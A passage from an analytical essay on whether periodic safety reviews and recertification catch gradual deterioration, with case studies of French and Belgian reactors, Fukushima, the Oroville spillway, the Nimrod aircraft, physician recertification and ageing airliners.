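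The tests at the first ten-yearly outages showed that leakage through some inner walls had increased more than the designers had predicted. The concrete had deformed, and some of the steel cables that hold it in compression had lost tension. EDF coated parts of the worst walls with resin. According to ASNR, every containment EDF treated this way has since met its leak limit.

This was slow drift in the strict sense, because the walls deteriorated gradually and no accident revealed it. EDF could compare the new results with an original measurement and a design prediction, and it had to meet a limit. The same test would be hard to run during normal operation because technicians have to pressurise the whole building. Again, though, they found the problem through a measurement that a separate rule could require without the rest of a PSR.

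French operators also correct drift outside the ten-year cycle. Since 2010, EDF has been checking ventilation systems reactor by reactor, because the cumulative effect of many modifications since construction may have altered the airflow. It repairs equipment and resets the flows where necessary, under an action plan separate from the PSR.

Inspectors can also fail to act on what a scheduled test shows. In 2025 EDF found marks on X-ray films of welds in the system that feeds water to the steam generators at Nogent 1. The same marks were visible on films from several earlier inspections, but nobody had taken the required action. The marks turned out to be harmless, but a count of completed inspections would have included each of the earlier ones as a success.

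### The flaws at Doel 3 and Tihange 2

In 2012, inspectors at Belgium's Doel 3 reactor, which had started up 30 years earlier, used ultrasound to look for cracks just beneath the reactor vessel's steel lining. They found none, but they found thousands of other flaws deeper in the metal. A second inspection confirmed them, and inspectors then found the same kind of flaw at Tihange 2, whose vessel came from the same manufacturer. The Belgian nuclear regulator, FANC, reported about 8,000 flaws at Doel 3 and about 2,000 at Tihange 2. After a more sensitive inspection in 2014, the counts rose to more than 13,000 and 3,000.

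The operator Electrabel and the regulator FANC attributed the flaws to hydrogen trapped in the steel when the manufacturer forged it in the 1970s. Earlier inspections had concentrated on the welds and the metal next to them, so nobody had examined most of the forged steel since the vessels were made. As at Civaux, inspectors were looking for one defect and found another. But the Belgian flaws were probably as old as the vessels, and the engineers found no evidence that they had grown in service. The inspection therefore caught a manufacturing defect, rather than slow drift, that routine oversight had missed for three decades.

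The discovery did lead engineers to look for drift. FANC allowed both reactors to restart in 2013, but Electrabel shut them down again in March 2014 after tests on a sample of similar flawed steel showed that radiation had made it more brittle than expected. The operator and outside experts spent more than a year on further tests and calculations before FANC allowed another restart in November 2015. Doel 3 closed for good in 2022 and Tihange 2 in early 2023, under Belgium's plan to phase out nuclear power.

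### Japan before 2011

Japan's periodic reviews before the Fukushima Daiichi accident did not reassess how large a tsunami the plant might face. In 1992 the government asked utilities to carry out a periodic safety review (PSR) of each reactor about every ten years, and in 2003 it made the reviews a legal requirement. Operators had to assess their operating experience, how they had applied new technical knowledge and, for older reactors, ageing. They did not have to reassess earthquakes, floods and other external hazards, although the IAEA's 2003 guide listed hazards as one of the 14 safety factors.

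The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident found that nobody had systematically and comprehensively reassessed the plant's vulnerability to external hazards during its lifetime. It listed periodic safety reviews and the re-evaluation of hazards among the areas where Japanese practice did not fully match international practice.

The operator, TEPCO, did revise its tsunami estimate, but outside these reviews:

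| Year | Estimated tsunami height | Reason for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Original design, based on the 1960 tsunami from Chile |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | New method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers |
| 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | Internal trial calculation with a larger earthquake offshore |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | Updated data on the seabed and tides |

The main reactor buildings stood about 10 m above sea level, so a tsunami as high as the 2008 figure could flood them. TEPCO's managers did not base new defences on that figure and asked the engineering society to study the matter further. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded the site and knocked out most of its emergency power.

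A separate exercise came closer to a compulsory reassessment. In 2006 the regulator issued new earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis, and told operators to check their existing plants against them. TEPCO planned to finish by June 2009, but in 2012 the Japanese parliament's investigation commission found that the company had postponed this to January 2016 and that the regulator had allowed the delay. The commission also found that both TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity.

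In February 2011, about a month before the accident, the regulator approved TEPCO's plan for running Fukushima Daiichi 1 past 40 years. The assessment behind that decision dealt with the ageing of equipment such as pipes and cables, so it could have been correct and still had no bearing on the tsunami.

The Japanese case is strong evidence that scheduled reviews do little good if they leave out the relevant hazard. It is weaker evidence against PSRs that include external hazards, since Japan's did not. The decline was also of a different kind from that of the leaking French containments. The sea was no more dangerous in 2011 than in 1966, but scientists had learned more about it, and the plant's defences had fallen further behind what they knew. A reviewer who compared the plant only with its last review would have found little change.

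### Why the effect is hard to measure

No published study seems to have isolated what PSRs contribute to safety. Researchers would have to know what would have happened without the review, and the cases above provide very little evidence of that. In France, inspections, repairs and upgrades take place during the same outage, while the regulator continues its ordinary oversight. If a reactor runs better afterwards, any of these could be the reason.

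Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem either. The United States has no PSR, and the American industry had no confirmed case of this type of stress corrosion by June 2026. Thomas reports no confirmed cases among 1,027 welds inspected between 2010 and 2022, and none among 69 American and 133 European welds tested between 2023 and 2025 with methods designed for stress corrosion. American piping also tends to contain more sulphur, which slows this kind of crack. The most likely explanation is therefore a difference in the pipes, rather than poor American inspection. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about either French or American oversight.

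Accidents are too rare to show whether PSRs prevent them. If the chance of serious core damage were one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and PSRs halved it, a fleet of 56 reactors would average 0.056 accidents over ten years without PSRs and 0.028 with them. In both cases the most likely result is no accidents, so a decade without one would be little evidence that PSRs work.

Regulators can count improvements instead, such as the 254 modifications planned for each reactor at Cattenom, but that count doesn't measure how much slow drift the review found. ASNR says the changes EDF is making under the fourth PSRs are significantly improving the safety of its reactors. That is probably true, though most of the major changes bring old reactors closer to newer standards. A system for cooling molten fuel, for example, makes a plant safer even if nothing in the plant had deteriorated.

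Operators could also compare the results of their probabilistic safety assessments, which estimate the likelihood of an accident, before and after a review. They could then estimate how much a new pump or generator had reduced the risk. But the comparison can only measure the review's effect on risks that the analysts have estimated properly. Before October 2021, an estimate of how often the pipes at Civaux might break would not have allowed for stress corrosion, because nobody expected it there.

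It would help if operators recorded whether each defect had developed since the last review, had existed since construction, or had become a shortfall only because the standard had changed. They could also note whether a routine test would have found it before it became dangerous. The leaking containments would then count as drift, unlike the Doel flaws. Even so, the record would leave out defects that every review had missed, so it would give only a minimum for the amount of drift and could not show what share the reviews caught.

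France's staggered timetable offers a possible comparison group. Reactors of the same type reach their ten-yearly outages in different years, mostly because of their age rather than a fault. Researchers could compare reactors that have just completed a review with similar ones still waiting, and count the old defects found in each group over the next few years. They would have to allow for age and for new faults introduced during the outage work. They would also need to separate the effect of the inspections from that of the PSR, perhaps by comparing outages with similar inspections where EDF had put very different amounts of work into the review.

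## Why do scheduled reviews miss problems that are already on record?

At Doel, nobody knew about the flaws in the reactor vessel until inspectors examined metal that earlier inspections had skipped. But the owner of Oroville Dam in northern California already had the relevant information on file. Geologists had mapped weak rock under the main spillway during its construction in the 1960s, and the spillway's concrete had cracked within a month of being poured. Consultants reviewed the dam about every five years from 1973 to 2014, but none of them connected these facts, and the spillway broke apart in February 2017.

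Two groups investigated the spillway failure. The California Department of Water Resources (DWR), which owns the dam, hired six outside specialists on federal orders, and they reported as the Independent Forensic Team (2018). DWR paid them but did not see their report until it was finished. Hendron, Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes*, examined the failure for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC licenses the dam and requires the five-yearly reviews, known as Part 12 reports, and it had asked this panel to look for faults in its own safety programme.

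### How the spillway failed

Oroville is the tallest dam in the United States, at 770 feet (235 m). When the lake is high, operators open gates at the top of the main spillway, and water runs down a concrete chute about 3,000 feet long towards the river. If the lake keeps rising, water flows over a separate emergency spillway, a long concrete weir above a natural hillside.

The design required the chute floor to be a concrete slab at least 15 inches (38 cm) thick. Builders laid pipes under it to drain groundwater, but the pipes stuck up into the concrete and left only about 7 inches above them. The slab cracked along almost every pipe. Whenever operators opened the gates, water ran through the cracks and joints into the ground below.

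The design called for steel anchors to hold the slab down, each reaching five feet into sound rock. But near where the slab later failed, the rock had weathered into something like soil to a depth of 60 to 75 feet. The specifications required builders to dig out such material and replace it with concrete. Instead, they dug only a foot or two below the planned level and set the slab and its anchors in the soft ground.

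Fast water can lift a slab like this. Where the flow hits a raised edge, it slows abruptly and its energy turns into pressure. An open crack or joint there lets the pressure reach the underside of the slab and push upwards.

On the morning of 7 February 2017, DWR was increasing the flow to about 52,500 cubic feet a second when two workers near the chute heard a bang and saw spray. By the time operators had closed the gates, a large section of slab was missing and there was a hole in the ground beneath it.

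The lake was still rising, so DWR had to choose between sending more water down the broken chute and letting the lake overflow. Its engineers and geologists wanted to send more down the chute. Operations staff feared that this would flood the power plant or bring down a transmission tower, and managers limited the flow. On 11 February the lake ran over the emergency spillway for the first time in the dam's history. The overflow was never more than 1.6 feet deep and stayed below 4% of the spillway's rated flow. Even so, it eroded the hillside back towards the weir so quickly that on 12 February the authorities ordered about 188,000 people downstream to evacuate. DWR opened the gates further, the overflow stopped that evening, and the weir held.

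### Warning signs that became normal

When DWR first used the chute in 1969, far more water came out of the drains than groundwater could explain. A report from that time attributed the water to leakage through the slab and called the flows "mystifying but probably not dangerous as the chute is anchored". It suggested asking the designers, but the forensic team found no record that anyone did.

That reassurance depended on the anchors, which were in soft ground in the weakest section. Anyone who followed up on the question in 1969 would have had good reason to check them. Instead, inspectors noted the cracks and heavy drain flows for decades with little concern, much as NASA had come to accept damaged O-rings.

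DWR repaired the slab in 1977, 1985, 1997, 2009 and 2013, and the patches usually began to deteriorate within a year or two. DWR treated the repairs as routine maintenance, so it did not send the 2009 and 2013 work to its regulators for approval. In 1995 FERC staff advised DWR to map the cracks and repairs, and DWR did so over the following years. But nobody used the maps to investigate why the same slab kept cracking, or compared them with the geology underneath.

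More frequent inspections would probably not have helped. Inspectors often looked at the chute only from the gates, where they could see just its upper, flatter part. But the forensic team thinks a closer look would have shown them only cracking and crumbling concrete, which they already knew about and did not consider serious.

### How weak rock became "solid" rock

The first geologists described the site accurately. Later authors had access to the same evidence and came to the opposite conclusion, as the forensic team's history of the documents shows:

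| Date | Document | Evidence in it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Early geology report | Deep, irregular weathering | Weathered rock will erode faster and may need protection |
| About 1970 | Final geology report | A map of weathered rock under the chute, but no detailed borehole logs | The opening passage describes fresh rock as hard and dense |
| 2005 | DWR memo on the emergency spillway | Borehole logs showing deep weathering at the weir | The bedrock will not erode |
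| 2009 | DWR study of erosion below the weir | A table listing weathered material up to 36.5 feet deep | Only 3 to 4 feet of soil can wash away |
| 2014 | Workshop on how the dam could fail | The conclusions of 2005 and 2009 | The rock is very resistant to erosion |

DWR wrote the 2005 memo because outside groups had questioned the emergency spillway's safety while the dam's licence was up for renewal. This event-triggered review failed in much the same way as the scheduled ones. Logs attached to the memo contradicted its conclusion, and FERC apparently did not notice. Four years later, the erosion study cited the memo as the reason for assuming a thin layer of soil, despite the figures in the study's own table.

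The map that geologists made during construction shows a band of badly weathered rock, about 75 feet wide, crossing the chute close to where it later failed. Yet Part 12 reports described the rock under the chute as competent or excellent. Hendron and colleagues conclude that some or all of the consultants had not read the original geology reports.

The 2014 reviewers came closest to finding the problem. In their workshop they identified essentially the failure that began in 2017, with the slab breaking up and water eroding the ground beneath it, but ruled it out because they believed the rock would resist erosion. They were also looking mainly for failures that would release the lake uncontrollably, and decided that this one would not. They may have been right about that, since the gates survived, but a spillway failure can force an evacuation without releasing the whole lake.

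The reviewers also thought the slab was in good condition. The forensic team suspects they mistook patches from 2013 for ones from 2009, and so took year-old repairs as proof that the older ones had lasted. That year's Part 12 report included drawings of the slab, but the team found no evidence that anyone had studied them.

### Updating a report and re-deriving it

A reviewer can update the last report by starting from its conclusions and asking what has changed since. The reviewer can also re-derive the report, which means going back to the drawings, borehole logs and measurements and working out again whether the conclusions are true.

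At Oroville, the five-yearly reviews were substantial, but they tended to focus on changes since the previous review. The Independent Forensic Team found descriptions that consultants had copied from one report to the next. According to Hendron and colleagues, eight Part 12 reports over nearly 45 years failed to address significant safety issues. The ninth, in 2014, raised some of them.

Updating works well for recent damage and is much cheaper, but it cannot correct an error in the first report. A consultant who compared the cracks of 2009 with those of 2004 could truthfully report little change. For the same reason, nine reports that relied on the same description of the rock gave hardly more assurance about it than one would have.

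The forensic team could not find any detailed review of the slab's design, construction and performance in the dam's history. It thinks such a review could have connected the cracks with the protruding pipes, and the drain flows with leakage through the cracks. The reviewers would also have found records of broken reinforcing steel and of the soft foundation. Together, these facts could have led them to conclude that water might lift the slab.

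The investigators had the advantage of knowing where to look. Hendron and colleagues themselves say that inspectors had no evident signs of approaching failure, and that it would have been difficult to link changes in the drain flows to the strength of the slab. DWR's documents were spread across several divisions, and some design calculations and flow measurements were missing. A full review in 2009 would have been expensive, and the reviewers might still have missed the danger.

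But the emergency suggests that the records were usable. After the chute failed, DWR's engineers and geologists went through the geological files and argued strongly against letting the lake run over the emergency spillway. They had an advantage over any earlier reviewer, because they had just watched water tear up rock that everyone had called solid. Still, they needed only a few days with the files to find the errors in DWR's 2005 and 2009 memos.

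### Too much to cover, and too little follow-up

One Part 12 report covered the whole Oroville–Thermalito complex, including several large dams and three power plants. Hendron and colleagues think the volume of material encouraged reviewers to skim and to concentrate on the parts that seemed critical. They recommend a separate report for the structures that hold back the main lake. The Zeebrugge ferry case, where nobody looked at the whole system, suggests that someone should, but a review of the whole needs enough people and money to examine each part properly. Otherwise it will repeat what earlier reports said about the parts.

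The reviews may also have done some harm by making DWR more confident. According to the California Department of Water Resources' *DSOD Inspection Reports*, a web page from after the failure, all previous state, federal and independent inspections had concluded that the dam and its spillways were safe to operate. The forensic team finds it understandable that DWR took comfort from such findings, but thinks it relied too much on its regulators to find problems, when the five-yearly reviews often lacked the scope and funding for a comprehensive examination. Hendron and colleagues call DWR's safety programme a compliance programme, because it gave staff no clear way to investigate concerns that regulators had not raised.

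They also criticise two lapses that concern other parts of the dam. In 2003, DWR abandoned the instruments that measured water pressure under the gate structure instead of replacing them when their readings became erratic. In 2014, the Part 12 consultants pointed out that nobody could produce the original stability calculations for the gate structure and the emergency weir. DWR proposed to update its earthquake studies before preparing new calculations, FERC agreed, and the calculations were not ready by February 2017.

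Neither lapse explains why the chute failed, since pressure readings and calculations for the gates would not have revealed soft ground hundreds of feet downhill. The missing calculations would have been more useful a few days later, when managers were deciding whether to risk sending water over the weir. In this case the scheduled review did find a gap, but it lacked a deadline that the owner could not postpone.

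Commentators disagree about how much blame individuals deserve. Robert Bea, an emeritus professor of civil engineering, concluded that state and federal overseers had been negligent, according to KQED's *Oroville Panel Says Dam Officials Missed Clues to Spillway Flaws*. The forensic team declined to blame any one person or organisation, and found many of DWR's weaknesses typical of large dam owners. If so, replacing Oroville's managers might not be enough, because other dams with a long series of satisfactory reports may have similar mistakes in their files. Hendron and colleagues mention one, Wanapum Dam in Washington state, where reviewers had apparently also accepted earlier summaries without checking the design calculations.

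### Was it slow drift or an original defect?

Both investigations found that water pressure lifted the slab, but they disagree about how this began. Hendron and colleagues think leaking water had been washing soft material into the drains for 50 years. They suggest that on 7 February part of the slab sank into the resulting gap, perhaps by only a few inches, and left a raised edge for the fast water to hit. They regard this as at least as plausible as uplift without any settling.

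The forensic team considers it less likely. The failure was sudden and began with a loud bang, which suggests that the slab was forced upwards. The team expects that gravel in the soft material would have stayed behind and kept any gaps shallow enough for the anchors to support the slab. Photographs from January also show none of the disturbance in the water that a sunken slab would cause. The argument about the anchors seems the weakest of these, because both groups agree that the anchors in this area were in poor ground. The team accepts that a little local settling could have contributed. The water destroyed the evidence at the starting point, so the question will probably stay open.

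If the ground was eroding slowly, regular measurements of how much water came out of the drains and how muddy it was might have given reviewers a warning. Hendron and colleagues note that leakage depends on the cube of a crack's width, so a crack that doubled in width would let in about eight times as much water. DWR tested the drain flows in 1969, but nobody tracked them systematically after that.

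On either account, something got worse over time. The slab had survived much larger flows than the one that broke it:

| Year | Peak flow down the chute (cubic feet a second) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Over 110,000 | Slab held |
| 1986 | About 137,000 | Slab held |
| 1997 | About 160,000 | Slab held |
| 2006 | Over 70,000 | Slab held |
| 2017 | About 52,500 | Slab failed |

In 1997 the Oroville spillway survived about three times the flow at which it failed in February 2017. The forensic team concluded that the slab had probably weakened in between through some combination of new damage, failing patches, spreading gaps underneath, rusting steel and weaker anchors. Oroville was therefore partly a case of slow drift, unlike Doel. But the drift was dangerous because the slab had so little strength to lose, whereas a sound slab on good rock could have aged for 50 years without coming close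 to failure.

This mixture of drift and an original defect favors re-deriving. Reviewers could have caught the defect at any of the nine reviews using only the construction records. They would have needed a long series of measurements to catch the drift, and nobody had taken them.

### FERC's two-tier cycle

FERC (2021) responded to the two investigations with Order No. 880, which took effect in April 2022. The order keeps the five-year interval, which dates from 1965, but alternates between comprehensive assessments and periodic inspections, so each takes place every ten years.

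The comprehensive assessment goes deeper than the old Part 12 review, adding an analysis of how the dam could fail and a partly numerical estimate of the risks. It is meant to provide what the forensic team had called for, which was a review of the original design, construction and later performance based on complete records. FERC alternates it with a periodic inspection, which is narrower than the old review and deals mainly with how the structures have performed since the last assessment.

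FERC also now requires a dam's owner to propose a team whose combined expertise suits that dam, because a single consultant often cannot judge every part of it. At Oroville, the forensic team doubted that a true spillway expert had ever played a significant role in designing, inspecting or repairing the spillways.

FERC argues that undiscovered problems are no more likely to persist than before, since consultants still come every five years. That is true of damage an inspector can see, but a mistake hidden in the construction records may go unnoticed until the comprehensive assessment, up to ten years away. This is still a big improvement on Oroville, where nobody had reviewed the chute that way in nearly 50 years.

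There is little public evidence yet on whether the new cycle finds more problems. Consultants had completed more than 60 of the new risk analyses by April 2025, and owners had submitted more than 50 comprehensive assessments, according to *FERC updates, supplemental guidance, and lessons learned regarding PFMAs and L2RAs* (2025), an announcement by USSD, an American dam engineers' society. These figures don't show what the reviews found. A count of how often an assessment overturned a conclusion in the previous report would be more informative. With a ten-year interval, the first full round should last until about 2032.

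### When the fresh look is only on paper

A rule can require a comprehensive review without ensuring that the reviewers keep an open mind. The British military learned this from the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The danger came from the original design and from modifications the RAF had made decades earlier.

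Between 2001 and 2005, the Ministry of Defence paid the Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, to prepare a safety case for the aircraft. That study should have identified the danger, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry into the accident, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that it had become a paper exercise. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a way to document that. BAE Systems handed over the work with about 40% of the hazards still open.

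Oroville's reviewers mostly did not go back to the original evidence. The Nimrod team had a mandate to do so but believed it already knew the answer. A comprehensive assessment of a dam could go wrong the same way, especially if the owner chooses the consultants and wants to finish on time.

Hendron and colleagues proposed a check on these reviews. Each year FERC would pick five to ten high-hazard dams whose reviews had just been completed, and an independent board of engineers and geologists would examine the reports. The owner or its consultants would then have to defend their conclusions in person, including whether the dam was built as designed.

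## Does recertification catch decline in people and machines?

Recertification is stricter than the reviews at Oroville because a doctor or an airliner loses approval without a new test or inspection. Some European product approvals also expire unless the maker renews them. A new test also makes it harder to copy conclusions from the last report, but it covers only what the examiners chose to test.

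### The ten-year examination for American doctors

American doctors need a state licence to practise. Many also hold a certificate from a specialty board, a private body that examines doctors in one field, and hospitals increasingly ask for it. Until 1990 the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certified doctors for life, and those doctors kept their lifetime certificates. Certificates issued since then run out after ten years unless the doctor completes the board's Maintenance of Certification programme, which traditionally included another examination. According to Rottman, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, all 24 boards in the American Board of Medical Specialties eventually set time limits, with examinations every six to ten years.

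The exemption for older certificates gave researchers a comparison group. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014), a study by ABIM employees in the medical journal JAMA, compared two groups of general internists, who treat adults for a wide range of conditions. One group had first certified in 1991 and had to recertify in 2001. The other had certified in 1989 and was exempt. The researchers followed patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and counted hospital stays that better outpatient care might have prevented:

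| | Had to recertify | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 956 | 974 |
| Patients | 84,215 | 69,830 |
| Preventable hospital stays per 1,000 patients a year, 1999–2000 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| The same, 2002–2005 | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Yearly cost per patient, 1999–2000 | $5,157 | $5,133 |
| The same, 2002–2005 | $7,633 | $7,793 |

Preventable hospital stays rose steeply among patients of both the doctors who had to recertify and those who didn't, probably because the patients were getting older. After adjustment, the two increases differed by 0.1 stays per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.9). A big effect is unlikely, because even at the favourable end of that interval the requirement would have prevented 1.7 stays per 1,000 patients, just under 3% of the later rate. Annual costs per patient grew by $167 less among the doctors who had to recertify, about 2.5% of the average cost. Those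 doctors may have ordered fewer unnecessary tests, but lower spending with a similar rise in preventable stays isn't clear evidence of better care.

This design controls well for age, since the groups certified only two years apart. It also avoids most self-selection, because the date of the first certificate decided who had to recertify. But the exempt doctors had held their certificates for 16 years at most when the study ended, so it couldn't have detected a decline that takes 25 or 30 years, which is the kind that lifetime certificates would leave unchecked.

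The same issue of JAMA carried a smaller study that did include more senior doctors. In *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues compared 71 internists whose certificates were time-limited with 34 whose certificates were not. The doctors looked after 68,213 patients at four Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Using a year of records from 2012–2013, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any of ten measures of care, such as how many patients with diabetes had their blood pressure under control. The odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.95 to 1.1.

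Some of those estimates were very imprecise. For prescribing beta-blockers after a heart attack, the confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 1.9, so either group could have been considerably better. The hospitals' computer system also reminded doctors about recommended care, which may have helped anyone whose knowledge had slipped.

Age is harder to account for. Hayes and colleagues adjusted for years since certification, but in this study the year of certification almost entirely determined the type of certificate. Doctors with lifetime certificates had held them for at least about 22 years, and hardly anyone with a time-limited certificate had held one that long. The statistical model therefore had almost no doctors of equal seniority to compare, and its estimate of how much of any difference came from age was a guess.

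*Certification status tied to physician performance measures* (Medical Xpress, 2018) reports a later study that did find an association. Bradley Gray of ABIM and colleagues studied 1,260 general internists who first certified in 1991, and 85,931 of their Medicare patients. Doctors who had kept up their certification did better on selected measures of whether patients received recommended care. The doctors were at the same stage of their careers, but they had chosen whether to recertify. A conscientious doctor is more likely both to renew a certificate and to order the recommended tests, so the certificate may have contributed nothing. The earlier study, which used a cut-off date to group doctors, did not find the association, and this adds to the suspicion that self-selection explains it, although the two studies also measured different outcomes.

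The wider literature is also inconclusive. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, a commentary, cites an analysis of 33 studies, of which 16 linked the programme to better results, 14 found no association and three found a negative one. The studies were too weak to support a firm conclusion. The best reading is that requiring doctors to recertify after ten years has little effect on their patients' hospital stays over the next few years, and that nobody has properly tested the effect late in a career.

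### Decline, or a change in the standard?

In *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013) expect most internists to lose knowledge after training unless they keep learning, but found little support for the claim that recertified doctors have healthier patients.

An examination can show what kind of knowledge has declined. Caddick and colleagues (2023), in the second part of the series by Rottman's group, describe a study by Day and colleagues that separated recertification questions about standards of care that had changed over the years from those about standards that had stayed the same. Older doctors did worse than younger ones only on the questions about changed standards.

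These older doctors had apparently kept what they once learned, but medicine had changed. If a board had given them their original examination again, it might have found no decline. Fukushima's sea defences had the same problem. A recertification test therefore has to use current standards, and somebody has to keep rewriting the questions.

Caddick and colleagues suggest that boards label every question as testing an old or a new standard, and track the gap in scores between older and younger doctors. If the programme works, the gap on new-standard questions should shrink over time. This would be a much more direct test than counting hospital stays, which depend on the patient's health and income as well as the doctor's knowledge. It would still only measure knowledge, and a doctor may know the current treatment without using it.

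### From one examination to a few questions a week

A doctor who knows the examination date can prepare for it. The result shows what the doctor knows after weeks of study, which may be much more than they knew in year seven of the ten-year cycle. Critics also called the preparation a waste of time. According to *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, a hostile account, many doctors saw themselves as cramming trivia to keep their jobs. The programme's price for general internists rose from $795 in 2000 to $1,940 in 2014, and one analysis put the average total cost to each at $23,607 over ten years. In 2014 ABIM began requiring an assessment every two years on top of the ten-yearly examination. Gilman, Miller and Goldstein (2017) write in *Board Certification* that internists went into open revolt. Nearly 23,000 doctors signed a petition to revoke the changes.

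Boards were already trying another method. In 2014 the American Board of Anesthesiology began a pilot in which doctors answered short questions throughout the year. According to Rottman and colleagues, the old examination measured what a doctor had learned, while the new questions were also meant to help the doctor learn. People tend to remember more when they study material repeatedly, with gaps in between, than when they study it all at once.

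ABIM's version is the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, which it opened to endocrinologists (specialists in hormones and diabetes) in 2022 as an alternative to the examination taken every ten years. Doctors get 30 questions online every three months, or 600 over a five-year cycle. After each answer they see whether they were right, with an explanation and references. From the second year they also get quarterly reports comparing them with other doctors and with a provisional pass mark. A doctor whose knowledge is slipping can find out within months, but the certificate is not at risk until the end of the cycle, when ABIM decides whether the doctor has passed.

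For *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning* (2026), Gray, Qian and colleagues surveyed 1,649 participating endocrinologists, and 1,015 replied. About 95% said they had learned something while answering questions, and 54% of those seeing patients said they had changed their care or planned to. Among doctors who read their progress reports, 77% of those with scores in the bottom quarter said the feedback had made them study more, compared with 60% in the top quarter. This is encouraging because the weakest doctors have the most to gain, but doctors with low scores were no more likely than the others to report changing how they treated patients.

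Six of the seven authors work for ABIM, and they acknowledge that they could not check whether any of the reported changes happened. Doctors who have just spent years answering questions may also want to believe that it was worthwhile. Gray and colleagues cite better evidence that the scores are meaningful. In an earlier study, hospital patients were less likely to die or be readmitted if their internist had scored well. That supports the assessment as a measure of doctors, but it doesn't show that taking the assessment improves them, which would require a comparison like the one between the doctors of 1989 and 1991.

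The new format is also open-book. Doctors may consult anything, including AI tools, except another person. This is closer to how they work, but Gray and colleagues warn that a doctor might score well without learning the material, and a doctor who had lost skill by relying on AI could keep passing.

### Revalidation in the UK

Before 2012, British regulators examined a qualified doctor's work only if a patient, colleague or employer raised a concern, according to *Reforming regulatory relationships*. Several scandals discredited this event-triggered review. In 1998 police arrested Harold Shipman, a family doctor who had murdered many of his patients. The following year the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors, voted to make all of them prove their competence periodically. *Can GPs working in secure environments in England re-license* reports that the GMC's first scheme would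 have relied on five years of completed annual peer reviews. It failed after Janet Smith, the judge who led the Shipman inquiry, rejected it as lacking the necessary standards and objectivity.

Revalidation, the system that began in 2012, still relies mainly on appraisal by colleagues. *The Evolving Purposes of Medical Revalidation in the United Kingdom* describes a five-year cycle in which doctors collect evidence about their work and discuss it with an appraiser every year. At the end of each cycle, a "responsible officer", a senior doctor in the same organisation, makes a recommendation to the GMC about the doctor's licence. Doctors who refuse to take part can eventually lose their licence. *Certified … now what?* lists six kinds of evidence that doctors must provide over the five years: continuing education, work to improve quality, significant events, feedback from colleagues, feedback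 from patients, and complaints and compliments.

Revalidation therefore covers much more of a doctor's work than ABIM's examination does. A surgeon who has become careless or rude could still do well in a written test, but colleagues and patients may mention the problem. But revalidation has no pass mark, and doctors gather most of the evidence themselves. The appraisers and the responsible officer may also share the habits of the hospital where they work. If everyone there has gradually come to accept long delays in reviewing test results, an appraiser may not see the delays as a fault in one doctor.

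There is little evidence on whether revalidation in the UK works. *Implementing medical revalidation in the United Kingdom* notes that the scheme had two aims, dealing with poor practice and helping all doctors improve, and that many doctors doubted it could achieve either. The Department of Health estimated its cost at £97 million a year. *Quality and impact of appraisal for revalidation*, from the scheme's early years, found limited evidence that it improved care. American researchers could use a large group of permanently exempt doctors for comparison, but British researchers have no such group because revalidation covers every licensed doctor in the UK.

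### Old airliners after the Aloha accident

On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot (5 m) section of the upper cabin tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight over Hawaii. One person died and 65 were injured, but the pilots managed to land. Metal fatigue and poor maintenance had weakened the fuselage. An airliner's skin stretches slightly each time the cabin pressurises, and after tens of thousands of flights small cracks can form and join up.

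In 1991 Congress ordered the FAA to inspect old airliners and their records. The resulting rule did not take effect until December 2003, and the FAA's *Aging Airplane Safety* (2005) finalized it. An airliner must have its first review within five years after its 14th year in service, and repeat reviews no more than seven years apart. An overdue aircraft may not fly in airline service, though the FAA can extend the deadline for a repeat review by up to 90 days.

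The review is fairly light. According to the FAA's *Aging Aircraft Inspections and Record Reviews* (2004), an inspector makes spot checks during heavy maintenance, when mechanics have already opened up the structure, and samples records of flights, major repairs and mandatory safety work. The FAA may leave these checks to approved private inspectors.

Airlines complained, with some justification, that the reviews duplicated existing rules. The law demands "the highest degree of safety", but the FAA considers that an operator has achieved this if it follows its approved maintenance programme. Such a review can catch a skipped task or a repair the airline lost track of, but it is unlikely to catch drift in the programme itself. The FAA had agreed to Alaska Airlines' longer intervals between wear checks on the MD-80's jackscrew, so an inspector comparing the records with the programme might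 have found them in order. The rule would not have covered the jackscrew's wear in any case, because it deals only with structural parts prone to fatigue cracks. When members of the public asked about ageing wires, the FAA replied that Congress had been concerned with structure.

Another part of the rule does examine the programme. It required operators of many airliners to adopt inspections based on damage tolerance. For these, engineers calculate how fast a crack would grow and how large it could get before the structure failed, then schedule inspections to find it in time. The calculated intervals replace ones that may have grown by habit.

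### When inspectors cannot see the cracks

Damage-tolerance inspections depend on cracks being visible for long enough to be found before the structure fails. In July 2009 the fuselage skin of a Southwest Airlines 737 failed in flight from metal fatigue, although everyone survived. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) describes a more general problem called widespread fatigue damage, in which many small cracks together leave a structure too weak. These cracks may be too small for inspectors to find reliably, and may then join and grow so quickly that the structure fails before the next inspection. According to the FAA, the damage becomes more likely with age and is certain if an aircraft flies long enough without intervention.

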